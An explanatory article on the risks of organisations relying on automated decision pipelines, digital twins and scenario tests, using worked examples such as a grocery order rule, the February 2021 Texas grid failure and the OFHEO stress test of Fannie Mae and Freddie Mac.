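# Risks of Relying on Automated Scenario and Decision Systems in Organisations

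## What automated scenario and decision systems do

An automated decision pipeline is a chain of software steps that turns data into a prediction, a plan and an action, with little or no human decision in between. Shops use such pipelines to reorder stock, warehouses use them to route goods, and telephone companies use them to design tariffs. Many include a trial stage, in which software simulates several courses of action on a model of the organisation and compares the results before anything changes in the real one. A digital twin is a model of this kind that keeps receiving data from the system it copies, so that it can predict how that system would respond to changes. *Digital Twins*, an article from the Indian School of Business, traces the idea to the 1960s, when NASA engineers built duplicate spacecraft on the ground to troubleshoot the Apollo missions.

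A pre-tested plan is a course of action that managers approve because it did well in simulation or on past data. How far anyone should trust it depends on each step that produced it.

### From data to action

In *Enterprise Digital Twins for Risk Free Business Experimentations*, Barat, Kulkarni and Bhattacharya (2022) describe most of such a pipeline in unusual detail. They work for Tata Consultancy Services, which sells the resulting product. Their client in early 2020 was a telephone company. About 16% of its customers paid by use, and each brought in 40–45% less revenue than customers on unlimited plans. The company intended to offer them a free trial of unlimited service and had to decide which plans to offer, and to whom.

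The pipeline first used records of devices, customer profiles, locations and usage for 374,000 customers to produce the starting values for a model.

The team modelled customers as small programs that react to events, such as an offer or a lockdown, by choosing among possible actions. It sorted the customers into 109 types and gave each type ranges of probabilities for its habits and preferences. The ranges came from machine learning on past customer data, and experts then adjusted them by hand. The resulting model takes a list of phone plans and projects customer numbers, revenue and calls to the help desk over time.

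Before using the model, the team ran it from January 2020 and compared its output with events up to April. Contrary to everyone's expectations, mobile data use did not jump under lockdown, because people at home used their fibre broadband and many customers had less money to spend. The team corrected the model. Barat and colleagues acknowledge that past records hold no clue to behaviour that has not yet occurred, so the team could not have foreseen this from past records alone.

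A scenario is a described set of future conditions for testing a plan. In this case, it was a lockdown followed by a phased reopening. The plan is tested in a controlled environment, meaning a simulation, sandbox or staging system that is meant to be separate from live operations. The system produces a set of projected figures for each combination of plan and scenario. Because the simulated customers behave partly at random, a single run is not very informative. The team averaged five runs, then added more until the averages changed by no more than a set tolerance. Additional runs reduce the effect of randomness but do not correct mistakes in the model itself.

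The comparison step turns those projections into a preference between plans. In the simulation, a $110 plan began to take customers from another, "Go Unlimited", from May 2020. When the price of Go Unlimited was raised from $100 to $130 and calls to Mexico and Canada and more video streaming were added, it grew without hurting the $110 plan. At $140 with still more streaming, it held the $110 plan back. Such a choice can't be based on a single number, because revenue, customer numbers and help-desk load may favour different options, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

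Approval turns the comparison into a decision. The marketing staff chose four unlimited plans. Barat and colleagues report that the simulation predicted the share of customers who accepted and kept the first offer with an error of no more than 0.2 percentage points. That is impressive if it holds up, but it is one figure from one campaign, reported by the vendor, which kept the underlying results confidential. The campaign also ran alongside the simulations, so this was not a clean advance forecast.

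People launched the telephone company's offers, but when execution is automatic, software takes the approved plan and issues purchase orders, prices or work schedules itself. ISB gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where a digital twin tests ways of picking and packing, and the most effective ones are then used on the floor.

Monitoring, the last step, takes in the results of the action and produces alarms, corrections and fresh data for the next round. Human oversight belongs mainly at this step, where people watch the system and have the authority and means to correct or stop it. Stopping it is only useful if the organisation has a fallback, meaning another way of working. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, requires that failures be unmistakable to the user and that manual control stay possible when automation fails. It also requires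 that taking over not depend on manual skills that may have faded while the automation did the work.

### A grocery chain and its order rule

A hypothetical example illustrates the arithmetic in one of these steps. Each evening, a shop in a grocery chain must decide how many units of a fresh product to order for the next day. Daily demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Each sale earns 4, and each unit left over at closing time loses 1.

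The trick is to ask about one unit at a time. Suppose the shop has already ordered Q units, and write F(Q) for the probability that demand is Q or less. One more unit sells only if demand exceeds Q, so its expected profit is

4 × (1 − F(Q)) − 1 × F(Q)

At Q = 100 the extra unit has an even chance of selling, and its expected profit is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. At 110 the chance is about 31% and the expected profit 0.54. At 120 it is about 16%, and the shop should expect to lose 0.21. The expression reaches zero where F(Q) = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the shop should stock up to the 80th percentile of demand. On a normal curve that point lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean:

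100 + 0.84 × 20 ≈ 117 units

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem* derives the general rule. The best order quantity is at the percentile of demand equal to the cost of having one unit too few, divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of having one too many. In one exercise, a shoe company makes 20 on each pair sold in season and loses 10 on each pair left over. If demand averages 500 pairs with a standard deviation of 100, the company should buy 544.

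If each shop in the grocery chain orders 117 units, its expected profit is about 372 a day, compared with 360 if it orders the average of 100. The shop also throws away about 19 units on a typical day and still sells out one day in five. A manager who cut the order because of the waste would lower expected profit, at least while the assumptions hold.

The formula assumes that the shop orders once, before it knows demand, and cannot keep leftovers for the next day. It also assumes that the shop knows the distribution of demand, but in practice the shop only has an estimate from past sales. The formula does not check that estimate, so if demand changes, the software keeps ordering 117 until a person or a program updates the mean.

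Suppose head office tests the rule on last year's sales, likes the result and switches it on everywhere. The rule is now a pre-tested plan, and the whole pipeline runs every night without a meeting.

### Fixed rules, statistical models and AI agents

Such a pipeline can contain very different kinds of software. A fixed rule is an instruction that a person wrote in advance, such as "order 117 every evening". It gives the same output for the same input, and anyone can read it. A statistical model estimates something from data. If the chain's software recalculates the mean and standard deviation each week, the order follows recent sales, but only in the ways the model's form allows. A normal curve, for example, does not account for a day when a road closure keeps everyone away. Machine-learning models are also statistical models, but they have far more estimated numbers, which are much harder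 to interpret.

AI agents are the newest kind. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) broadly defines an agent as a software system that includes one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. Most agents that companies now install use a large language model to plan steps towards a goal and carry them out with tools such as a web browser or a purchasing system. If the chain told an agent to keep the shelves full at low cost, the agent might email a supplier, change a price or rewrite the forecast. Nobody can list all of the agent's possible actions, whereas the order rule has only one.

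The word "agent" can be misleading here. The "agents" in the telephone company's model were simulated customers with no access to anything outside the simulation. Most working systems also combine different methods. Barat and colleagues used written rules, probabilities and learned behaviour in the same simulated customers, and an AI agent may well call a fixed formula to set its order quantity.

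### Degrees of automation

Feng and colleagues stress that a system's autonomy, or how much it may do without a person, is separate from its capability. For example, a very capable agent may have to ask before every step, while a simple one may run all day unsupervised. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from the range of tools an agent can use, since a program that can only use a calculator may work without any supervision and do little harm.

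The standard way of grading automation comes from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978 for the remote control of undersea equipment. The FAA standard reproduces a version that runs from no assistance to action without human intervention. For an organisation, the most useful way to group the levels is by what happens when nobody responds.

| The system | If nobody responds | Levels on the FAA's scale | In the grocery chain |
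|---|---|---|---|
| only advises | nothing happens | offers all the options, a short list or one suggestion; acts after approval | the screen shows 117 and the manager places or confirms the order |
| acts unless a person objects | the action goes ahead when time runs out | allows a limited time for a veto | the order leaves at 10 p.m. unless the manager changes it |
| acts alone | the action has already happened | acts and then informs someone, or informs no one | the manager learns of the order when the lorry arrives |

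A small software change can turn a system that advises into one that acts unless a manager vetoes it. An action that would once have waited for a busy or absent manager then goes ahead. The boundary is also less clear in practice than the table suggests, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A manager who confirms every suggestion by reflex has in effect turned an advisory system into one that acts alone. Feng and colleagues treat such rubber-stamping as an unsolved design problem. Their scale for AI agents has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of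 agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the same five roles and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels. Most AI agents are not yet fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the competing definitions.

A single rating of how automated a system is hides differences between its functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A grocery chain, for example, could fully automate its sales records and its forecast but leave a person to send the order.

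Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects more fundamentally to the single line from human control to computer control. It implies that every gain in automation reduces human control, which he thinks is false. Cameras and lifts are highly automated, yet their users still feel in charge of them. He would plot automation and human control on two separate axes and, for complex and poorly understood tasks, aim for high levels of both. Some tasks, such as deploying an airbag, happen too fast for a person to approve them. An overnight grocery order leaves enough time, so the chain could automate every step and still give managers a spending cap, a pause button and a readable log. The FAA is more cautious and recommends that, for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation do no more than suggest a preferred action.

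### Why organisations adopt these systems

Speed is the easiest benefit to see. In *Digital Twins Move from the Asset to the Enterprise*, Costigan and Escobosa describe the digital twin of the restaurant chain Wendy's, which covers 3,500 trucks, 34 distribution centres and 6,450 restaurants. During a syrup shortage, the system identified the problem and simulated solutions in five minutes, which would once have taken more than a dozen people a full day. Costigan and Escobosa are executives at Salesforce, a business-software company with a commercial interest in the idea, but they admit that digital twins of whole enterprises are a new concept and that the data behind them are sometimes incomplete.

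Another attraction is consistency, since a rule treats every shop alike and does not vary from day to day. Simulation also makes it easier to try things out. A live experiment on customers takes weeks and may annoy them, whereas simulating another tariff takes some computing time and, according to its promoters, carries no risk. Some organisations report concrete gains. ISB cites a hospital in Dublin that modelled its radiology department with the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers and cut waits by 13 minutes for CT scans and 25 minutes for MRI scans.

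The best recent figure on current use is for AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people from May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling up agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Use is lower within any single function. *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, IDM's trade-press reading of the same survey, gives 12% for IT and 3% for manufacturing. Half of respondents said AI helped them make better decisions, and 37% said it had any effect on operating profit. These results are all self-reported, and the survey does not show how many of the agents act without approval. Its agent figures also exclude the older rules and statistical models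 that make automatic decisions.

### Distribution shift, brittleness and overconfidence

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was built or tested on and those it is now used in. For example, a commuter who times the drive to work in August may underestimate it in September, when the schools reopen. A shift that develops gradually after a model goes into use is called drift.

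A brittle system performs well under expected conditions and fails abruptly outside them. A car's navigation system may guide its driver perfectly for years, then keep directing the car back to a bridge that has just closed. The driver could not have predicted this failure from the system's past performance. Some systems get only slightly worse when conditions change, which is easier to manage.

Overconfidence is being more certain that a plan will work than the evidence justifies. Unlike the other two terms, it describes the people who rely on the system. For example, a traveller who makes a tight railway connection three times in a row might then book a non-refundable flight that depends on it. Three successes are weak evidence that the connection is reliable, because even one that fails three days in ten will work three times in a row about a third of the time.

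## Where the simulated organisation differs from the real one

The model of the organisation is the first place where a pre-tested plan can go wrong. Aerospace engineers did much of the early work on digital twins, using well-established physics to predict wear in airframes and engines. No comparable scientific laws govern a company, as Barat and colleagues point out, so whoever builds a twin of one must base the behaviour of customers and staff on something else.

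The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter in a report by the body that advises the US government on science, applies the term "digital twin" to social systems as well as engineered ones. Its definition requires a twin to predict beyond the available data, which makes the twin useful for decisions but also hard to check.

### Ingredients of an organisational twin

A simulation starts from process data, such as what is in stock, which customer has which contract, and how long each order took. According to Barat and colleagues, these records are incomplete and scattered in most companies.

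The builder then needs rules of behaviour. Some are easy to get because people in the company know them, such as "send a reminder when an invoice is 30 days late". Others have to come from data. In Barat and colleagues' approach, a simulated customer can give each possible action a weighted score and pick one of the best. The weights express how much price or brand matters to that type of customer, and come from experts or past data. Where the team has neither knowledge nor data, it gives the simulation a range of probabilities to draw from. Some vendors now skip these rules and have a language model play the customer.

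The simulation combines sales records with somebody's guess about how people react to prices, and the dashboard shows the result as a single curve. A manager who sees projected revenue rise by 3% can't tell how much of the rise depends on the records and how much on the guess.

Barat and colleagues check their twins in several ways. Experts confirm that the model contains the relevant parts of the business, and the team regularly reloads the starting values from the real system. The team also replays known past periods to see whether the results match. Only the replay compares simulated behaviour with real behaviour, and it does so only for past periods.

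### Reproducing the past and predicting a change

Suppose the grocery chain sells strawberries at 4 a box in winter and 3 in summer. A typical shop sells 100 boxes a day in winter and 180 in summer, and each box costs the chain 1. Head office wants to know whether to charge 3 in winter too.

Two analysts build models. In the "price model", the lower price accounts for the whole difference of 80 boxes. In the "season model", the price accounts for 20 boxes and the season for the other 60, because people like strawberries in June. Both models reproduce every past figure exactly, but their predictions differ for winter strawberries sold at 3. The price model predicts 180 boxes and a daily profit of 360, while the season model predicts 120 boxes and a profit of 240. The shop currently makes 300 a day, so the price cut would raise profit under the first model and lower it under the second.

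Selling strawberries cheaply in a few shops for a week in January would probably help separate the effect of price from the effect of season. Ten more years of the same pricing would not help, because price and season have always changed together.

The missing factor in this example is obvious, but the same problem is harder to spot when there is feedback, with two quantities influencing each other. Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026) describe two such systems in *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins*, a mathematical preprint. If the quantities are discounts and sales, bigger discounts raise sales, and managers give bigger discounts on whatever is selling well. Raising the discount by one standard deviation raises sales by 0.2 standard deviations in the first system and 0.4 in the second. The managers' reactions also differ, by just enough to make the records of the two systems look identical, with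 a correlation of 0.5 between discounts and sales in both. An analyst who treated that correlation as the effect of discounts would get 0.5 for both systems, two and a half times the true effect in the first.

The telephone company's twin had the same problem. The replay of January to April 2020 tested it on the past, but the marketing staff wanted to know how customers would react to changed plans and prices. One simulation indicated that adding Disney+ or Apple Music would hardly affect how many people accepted an offer, so the company saved the cost of the subscriptions. The prediction may well have been right, but a company that acts on such a prediction never collects the data that could prove it wrong. Barat and colleagues also credit the simulations with doubling the acceptance rate the company would otherwise have expected and cutting customer losses by about 1%. These are a vendor's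 claims about its own product, and the paper describes no comparison group.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

Verification is one of three tasks that the National Academies set out for establishing trust in a model. It means checking that the code correctly solves the model's equations. If a programmer typed 0.48 instead of 0.84 into the grocery chain's order rule, each shop would order 110 units instead of 117, and verification should catch the error. It would not catch anything wrong with the strawberry models, whose code may be flawless.

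Validation means determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended use. A digital twin that forecasts next week's sales well at current prices may be useless for choosing a new price, so a vendor's claim that a twin is "validated" means little unless the vendor says which use it was validated for.

Uncertainty quantification means working out how far off the result could be and how much each source of error contributes. An analyst who can't choose between the strawberry models should report winter sales of 120 to 180 boxes and a profit of 240 to 360. Profit could therefore rise or fall from the current 300, so the models do not settle the decision. If the analyst reported only the midpoint, 150 boxes, the profit would be exactly 300 and head office might conclude that the price makes no difference.

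Many tests check whether the twin gets the average and the spread right, but Dadgostari and Nazemi show with a simple example why this may not be enough. A bell curve and a skewed distribution can have the same mean and standard deviation but different tails. The chance of landing more than two standard deviations above the mean is 2.3% for the bell curve and 5.0% for the skewed one. For a shop with average daily demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, demand would exceed 140 on 8 days a year under the bell curve and 18 days under the skewed distribution.

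All three tasks are harder for models of organisations than for models of machines. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) describes the methods for assessing a model's accuracy as mature for some physical models of a single component, but less mature for models fitted to data and for systems of many coupled parts. A digital twin of an organisation is usually fitted to data and has many coupled parts. New checks may also be needed whenever the data, the organisation or the question changes.

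In 2024 the committee found no common standards for reporting such checks. People working in several fields also repeatedly told it that the publicity around digital twins outweighed the evidence of their success. The evidence may have improved since, but a buyer can still reasonably ask for the results of all three tasks. The committee accepted that doing these tasks properly would almost certainly slow progress.

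### What experiments leave open

A live trial can settle the strawberry question, but some questions remain open even after perfect experiments. Suppose the telephone company offers a discount to a random half of the customers whose contracts are about to end. Of those without the offer, 50% stay. Of those with it, 70% stay. At least two different markets would produce exactly these results:

| Out of 100 customers | Market A | Market B |
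|---|---|---|
| stay with or without the discount | 50 | 30 |
| stay only with the discount | 20 | 40 |
| stay only without the discount | 0 | 20 |
| leave either way | 30 | 10 |

In Market B, 20 customers stay only if they are not offered the discount, possibly because the offer reminds them that they are free to leave. The company cannot find out which market it is in by repeating the experiment, because no customer can both receive the offer and not receive it.

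For many decisions this doesn't matter, because the discount keeps 20 more customers out of every 100 in both markets. But suppose a manager asks whether a particular customer who received the discount and stayed would have stayed without it. The probability is 50 out of 70, or 71%, in Market A and 30 out of 70, or 43%, in Market B. Questions about what would have happened to a given case under different circumstances are called counterfactuals.

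Dadgostari and Nazemi prove a far more general version. They start with any finite set of experiments and a system without reversals like those in Market B. The system must have a component, here the customer's decision to stay, that meets these conditions:

- Neither the experiments nor the planned change alters how the component itself works. The company may vary the discount, but it doesn't replace the customer's way of deciding.
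- Something that the component does not itself influence feeds into it, and the planned change shifts that input. Here the input is the discount.
- The component affects the result that the question is about.

There is then a second system that produces the same distribution of results in all the experiments but gives different counterfactual answers in a non-negligible share of cases. If the second system is the real one, a test that would accept a correct twin of the original system is just as likely to accept that same twin, even though its counterfactual answers are wrong in those cases.

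Dadgostari and Nazemi build the second system by altering the component's hidden disturbance, which is everything about the customer that the model does not record. In the simplest case, positive and negative values of this disturbance are equally likely, so they can reverse its sign for values within a certain band without changing the overall distribution. They also let the edges of the band depend on the input, so the same customer can fall inside the band with a discount and outside it without one. The twin's answer for that customer is then wrong by twice the size of the disturbance, multiplied by the component's effect on the result, and this error can be large.

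Assuming monotonicity solves this problem. Under this assumption, a larger hidden disturbance always leads to a larger outcome, whatever the inputs, so customers keep the same ranking by outcome when circumstances change. In the discount example, this means that a discount never drives anyone away. That may be reasonable, but the company has to justify it from what it knows about its customers, because the experiments cannot confirm it.

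Despite this theorem, claims about an intervention's effect on a whole population remain testable, so a company deciding whether to offer everyone a discount needs only the 50% and 70% figures. The theorem matters when a company uses its twin to identify which individuals a discount would persuade, or to decide afterwards which customers a campaign kept. It proves that a misleading second system exists, but does not show how often real organisations resemble one. All the paper's numerical examples are synthetic.

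Dadgostari and Nazemi give organisations with a lot of feedback a more practical warning about loops that the model leaves out. In the grocery chain, for example, two neighbouring shops might each lose half a sale for every extra sale the other makes. A promotion at one shop would raise its sales by 100 if the other did not exist. Once each shop's change in sales has fed back to the other, the promoted shop gains 133 and its neighbour loses 67, so the chain gains 67 in total. A model that leaves out the link between the shops predicts no effect on the neighbour and a total gain of 100. If the chain uses the correct model for these shops in a town where each shop loses only 0.3 of a sale, the model predicts that the neighbour will lose 67 sales when it actually loses 33.

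The remedy in this second case is to measure the changed link again in the new town and keep the unchanged parts of the model. Dadgostari and Nazemi prove that such a hybrid gives the right answer if the replaced and retained parts are both correct. Some loops can also settle in more than one stable state. Two competing shops might end up in a price war or a truce, and a twin that models every mechanism correctly could still predict the wrong outcome.

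### Language models as simulated customers

A language model can play a customer without anyone writing rules for the role. *Posterior Twins* (Das, 2026) reports a test of this idea by Twinning Labs, which sells such simulations and employs Das. The test used 226 items from a benchmark that draws on about 210 studies with some 400,000 participants. For each item, Das compared the models' answers on an ordered scale with those of real people.

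One measure, modal accuracy, divides the distance between the model's most common answer and the people's most common answer by the length of the scale, then subtracts the result from 1. On a five-point scale, a score of 0.77 would therefore mean an average miss of about 0.9 points, not that the model was right 77% of the time. A program that always answered 3 on that scale would score at least 0.5, and Das's results include no such simple baseline.

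The other measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the real distribution. Suppose 40% of people answer 5 when asked about a new price, 30% answer 3 and 30% answer 1. A model that always answers 5 has perfect modal accuracy, but its Wasserstein distance is 1.8. A company that relied on the model would not learn that 30% of customers firmly reject the price.

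| Model | Modal accuracy (higher is better) | Wasserstein distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.770 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.762 | 3.99 |
| TL-Twin Delta (vendor's own) | 0.750 | 2.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.749 | 2.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.742 | 4.19 |
| TL-Twin Alpha (vendor's own) | 0.705 | 1.16 |

The vendor's Alpha model came closest to the real distributions but did worst at predicting the most common answer, so a buyer would have to know which of these matters for a given decision. Das gives no margins of error, which makes small gaps in the table hard to interpret. The company also keeps the details of its models secret. Das expects the product's use of each client's own customer records to improve the predictions, but the benchmark did not test this.

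Both measures describe groups. Das gives no figure for how often a simulated customer matched the individual it stood for, and good results for groups are weak evidence of accuracy for individuals. If 70 out of 100 customers will stay, a program that labels 70 of them at random as "stays" gets the group total exactly right but is right about only 58% of the individuals on average.

### When errors do little harm

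Some errors have little effect. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated 20 zones in four buildings for 30 days. Every 15 minutes, a controller applied a fixed rule, not a learned model, that boosted the ventilation if carbon dioxide had reached 1,000 parts per million. One version of the controller received the true carbon dioxide level, which no real controller has. Another used a sensor with noise, missing readings and gradual drift. Both versions faced the same occupants, weather and random disturbances.

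The two controllers disagreed on 2.59% of decisions with normal drift and 7.00% with eight times as much. Even at the higher level, the share of time above 1,000 parts per million differed by only 0.2 percentage points, energy use by about 0.3% and comfort by less than 0.1 on a 100-point scale. By comparison, never boosting the ventilation lowered comfort by 11 points.

Saad Saoud suggests several reasons. The sensor caused unnecessary boosts about as often as it caused missed ones, so they partly cancelled out. Carbon dioxide also changes slowly, which gives the controller time to correct a wrong decision. Many disagreements arose close to the threshold, where the choice of action makes little difference. Using the median of the last three readings to clean up the data increased disagreement under normal drift to 6.31%, because the median lagged behind the true level.

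Small departures from the grocery chain's order rule similarly cause little loss. A shop that orders 110 units instead of 117 loses about 1.8 a day in expected profit. The loss grows faster than the error, so a shop that orders 100 units loses about 12 a day.

The experiment was limited because the "real" building was itself a simulation, and Saad Saoud tested a faulty sensor rather than a faulty model of the building. The sensor also drifted in both directions. Saad Saoud acknowledges that a constant bias may do more damage, because it keeps pushing readings across the threshold in the same direction. If the season model is correct, the strawberry price model has a constant bias. It overstates the effect of the price in every shop on every winter day, so the errors don't cancel out. A chain of 200 shops that cut its winter price based on the model would lose 60 a day in each shop, or 12,000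 a day in total, until someone compared the takings with the forecast.

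## How the choice of scenarios limits what a test can find

Even a perfect model of the grocery chain could reveal only the weaknesses that appear under the conditions someone chose to simulate. If head office tests its order rule on rainy weeks, holiday weeks and a rise in milk prices, the results won't show whether the rule would cope with a warehouse strike or leave the shelves empty within two days.

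### How planners build scenario sets

Many planners base their scenarios on past events. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests every year whether large banks have enough capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) to survive a severe recession. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the test's main scenario follows the pattern of US recessions since the Second World War. Staff choose a path for unemployment first, then set the other economic measures to match it.

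Historical scenarios are realistic in that the conditions they combine did occur together. But they leave out anything that has not happened yet, and a short record contains few severe episodes. The Federal Reserve therefore allows itself to add "salient risks", features of the current economy that look more dangerous than usual, although this helps only if someone recognises the danger in advance.

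Another method is random sampling, in which a computer draws each uncertain quantity from a probability distribution and produces thousands of scenarios. Some will be combinations that nobody would have thought of. But the computer uses only the distributions and connections that the modeller gave it, and the modeller can easily leave out a cause that affects many things at once.

Suppose the grocery chain has 200 shops, each with average daily demand of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, and a warehouse that can supply 21,000 units a day. If the software draws each shop's demand independently, high and low figures mostly cancel out, and the warehouse runs short on about one day in 5,000. If hot weather instead moves demand at all the shops together, so that the correlation between any two is 0.5, the warehouse runs short on more than one day in three. The figures for any single shop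 are the same in both cases, so checking the shops one by one would not reveal the mistake.

### The Texas grid in February 2021

In February 2021, a shared cause, extreme cold, disabled power plants across Texas. No AI was involved. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an investigation by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body responsible for grid reliability (NERC), reports that an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was out of action for more than two days. That was nearly half of the state's record winter demand of 69,871 megawatts. A hypothetical winter plan that allowed for outages equal to a fifth of that demand, about 14,000 megawatts, would have underestimated the actual loss by about 20,000 megawatts.

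The plants' failures were linked. Utility Dive (2021) reports that the cold affected more than 1,000 generating units across the region, and that 57% of them ran on gas and struggled mainly to get fuel. A planner who treated each plant's chance of failure as independent would have judged an outage on this scale almost impossible. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered 20,000 megawatts of rolling blackouts to keep the grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* (2021).

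Cold weather had already endangered power supplies in Texas and other parts of the United States in 2011, 2014 and 2018, so planners could have used those events to write a scenario in which many plants froze at once.

### What experts leave out

Experts can imagine events that no dataset contains, but they may reject a future that doesn't suit them. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center, which had long dominated human spaceflight. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and planners wrote scenarios in which private companies and other countries played a growing part. The center's leaders rejected these scenarios at a retreat in 2006. Many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and they wrote their own scenarios, which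 kept the traditional assumptions.

One of the rejected scenarios had described the center as an "integrator" that would link NASA with commercial and foreign partners, and this idea later led to alliances and partnerships with industry. But testing a plan in 2006 against the leaders' own scenarios would not have shown how it would fare alongside private spaceflight.

### Scenarios written with language models

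Language models can now do part of this work. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* how the Finnish food producer Fazer and the British insurer Unum Limited used them. Both companies began with the "ghost scenario", the often unspoken assumptions about the future that a company's current strategy depends on.

Fazer had first asked what would happen if its sales volume or margins dropped sharply. Its planners found these questions too focused on the company itself, so they listed 15 assumptions that its senior managers shared. Twenty senior staff worked on eight of them at a two-day workshop, and the planners then wrote about half a dozen scenarios that challenged the most important assumptions. In one scenario, climate change damaged the crops that Fazer buys, despite efforts to prevent it. Until then the company had mainly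 thought of climate change as a reason to cut emissions.

At Unum, the strategy team used language models to find sources on 15 topics and then checked the sources themselves. Specialists at a workshop worked out several ways Britain could develop up to 2040. A language model turned the final four scenarios, including the ghost scenario, into stories about daily life.

Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time needed to produce these stories and the accompanying videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. Two of the article's four authors work for these companies, so the estimates are partly a self-assessment. They also cover only speed. The article does not compare the breadth of these scenario sets with that of sets made without AI, and in both companies people chose which assumptions to challenge.

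Ramirez and colleagues think a language model can help executives get past their own firm's groupthink, which seems plausible, since it draws on far more material than any management team has read. But a program that produces likely text may keep returning to futures that many people have already written about. In Das's test of simulated customers, some models reproduced the spread of real answers badly, though answering survey questions is a different task from writing scenarios. Chermack and colleagues mention that several papers on AI did not get through the editorial and review process for the special issue on scenario planning they edited for a management journal.

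A company could run its own comparison fairly cheaply. It could ask a group of managers and a language model for ten scenarios each, then have someone who doesn't know which set is which count the different causes of trouble in each. A higher count would mean a broader set, though some of the extra causes might be absurd.

### Stretching the imagination and setting a pass mark

Scenarios like Fazer's are meant to make people think. In the method that Ramirez and colleagues use, a scenario succeeds if it leads a manager to notice an assumption and reconsider it. A good scenario is "plausible, not probable", so people don't have to agree on how likely it is.

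A scenario used as a pass mark determines whether a plan goes ahead or how much capital a bank must hold. It has to be precise enough to calculate with, the same for everyone tested, and severe enough for a pass to be meaningful. Somebody therefore has to judge how much severity is worth the rejected plans or extra capital that come with it.

Problems arise when people confuse the two uses. Suppose a management team writes six scenarios at a workshop and later reports that its plan succeeded in five of them. The team didn't choose the scenarios in proportion to their probability, and the one in which the plan failed may be the most likely, so the result doesn't mean that the plan has a five-in-six chance of success.

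An organisation that designs its own test scenarios also has a reason to make them easy. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study in which Wade and co-authors examined the climate scenarios published by 24 large Australian companies. Most of the companies gave little detail on how they had built the scenarios or used them in their strategy. Their temperature projections and data varied so much that investors could hardly compare the companies, and each company could pick whichever scenario suited it. Only some companies showed concrete changes in investment, business models or risk management.

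### The stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructs a case in which a government agency set the pass mark. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy American mortgages from lenders or guarantee them against default. In June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. In 1992 Congress had created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and instructed it to base part of their capital requirement on a stress test. The test used statistical models, not AI.

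Each quarter, OFHEO put the companies' current mortgages into a model that estimated how many borrowers would default and how many would repay early. It ran the model through ten years of bad conditions, once with rising and once with falling interest rates, and added up the income and losses. The result was the amount of capital each company needed to get through the ten years, plus 30% for management and operational risk.

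The law required OFHEO to base the scenario on the worst historical losses on loans made over at least two years in a group of neighbouring states with at least 5% of the US population. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. The scenario's house prices followed those of the West South Central region from 1984 to 1993.

The rule took effect in the third quarter of 2002. That year the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag wrote in the series *Fannie Mae Papers* that the two companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard. Both reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government deemed them insolvent and took control of them, and the Treasury eventually provided $187.5 billion.

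Part of the failure came from the model rather than the scenario. OFHEO had estimated its model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. Frame and colleagues tested the model using the actual house prices and interest rates. Defaults during the crisis were still four to five times as high as the forecast. For late 2007, the predicted two-year default rate was around 0.5%, while the actual rate was about 2%.

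One reason was that small deposits had become much riskier. In data from before 2000, borrowers with a deposit of less than 10% were about four times as likely to default as those with more than 40%. In data from 2001 to 2008, they were 16 times as likely. A machine-learning model that OFHEO had fitted to the same old loans and never retrained would have had the same problem, because the old data did not contain the later pattern.

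The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would fall by 11% from peak to trough, but they fell by almost 18%. Worse, prices in the scenario rose by 2% over the first ten quarters, although borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan.

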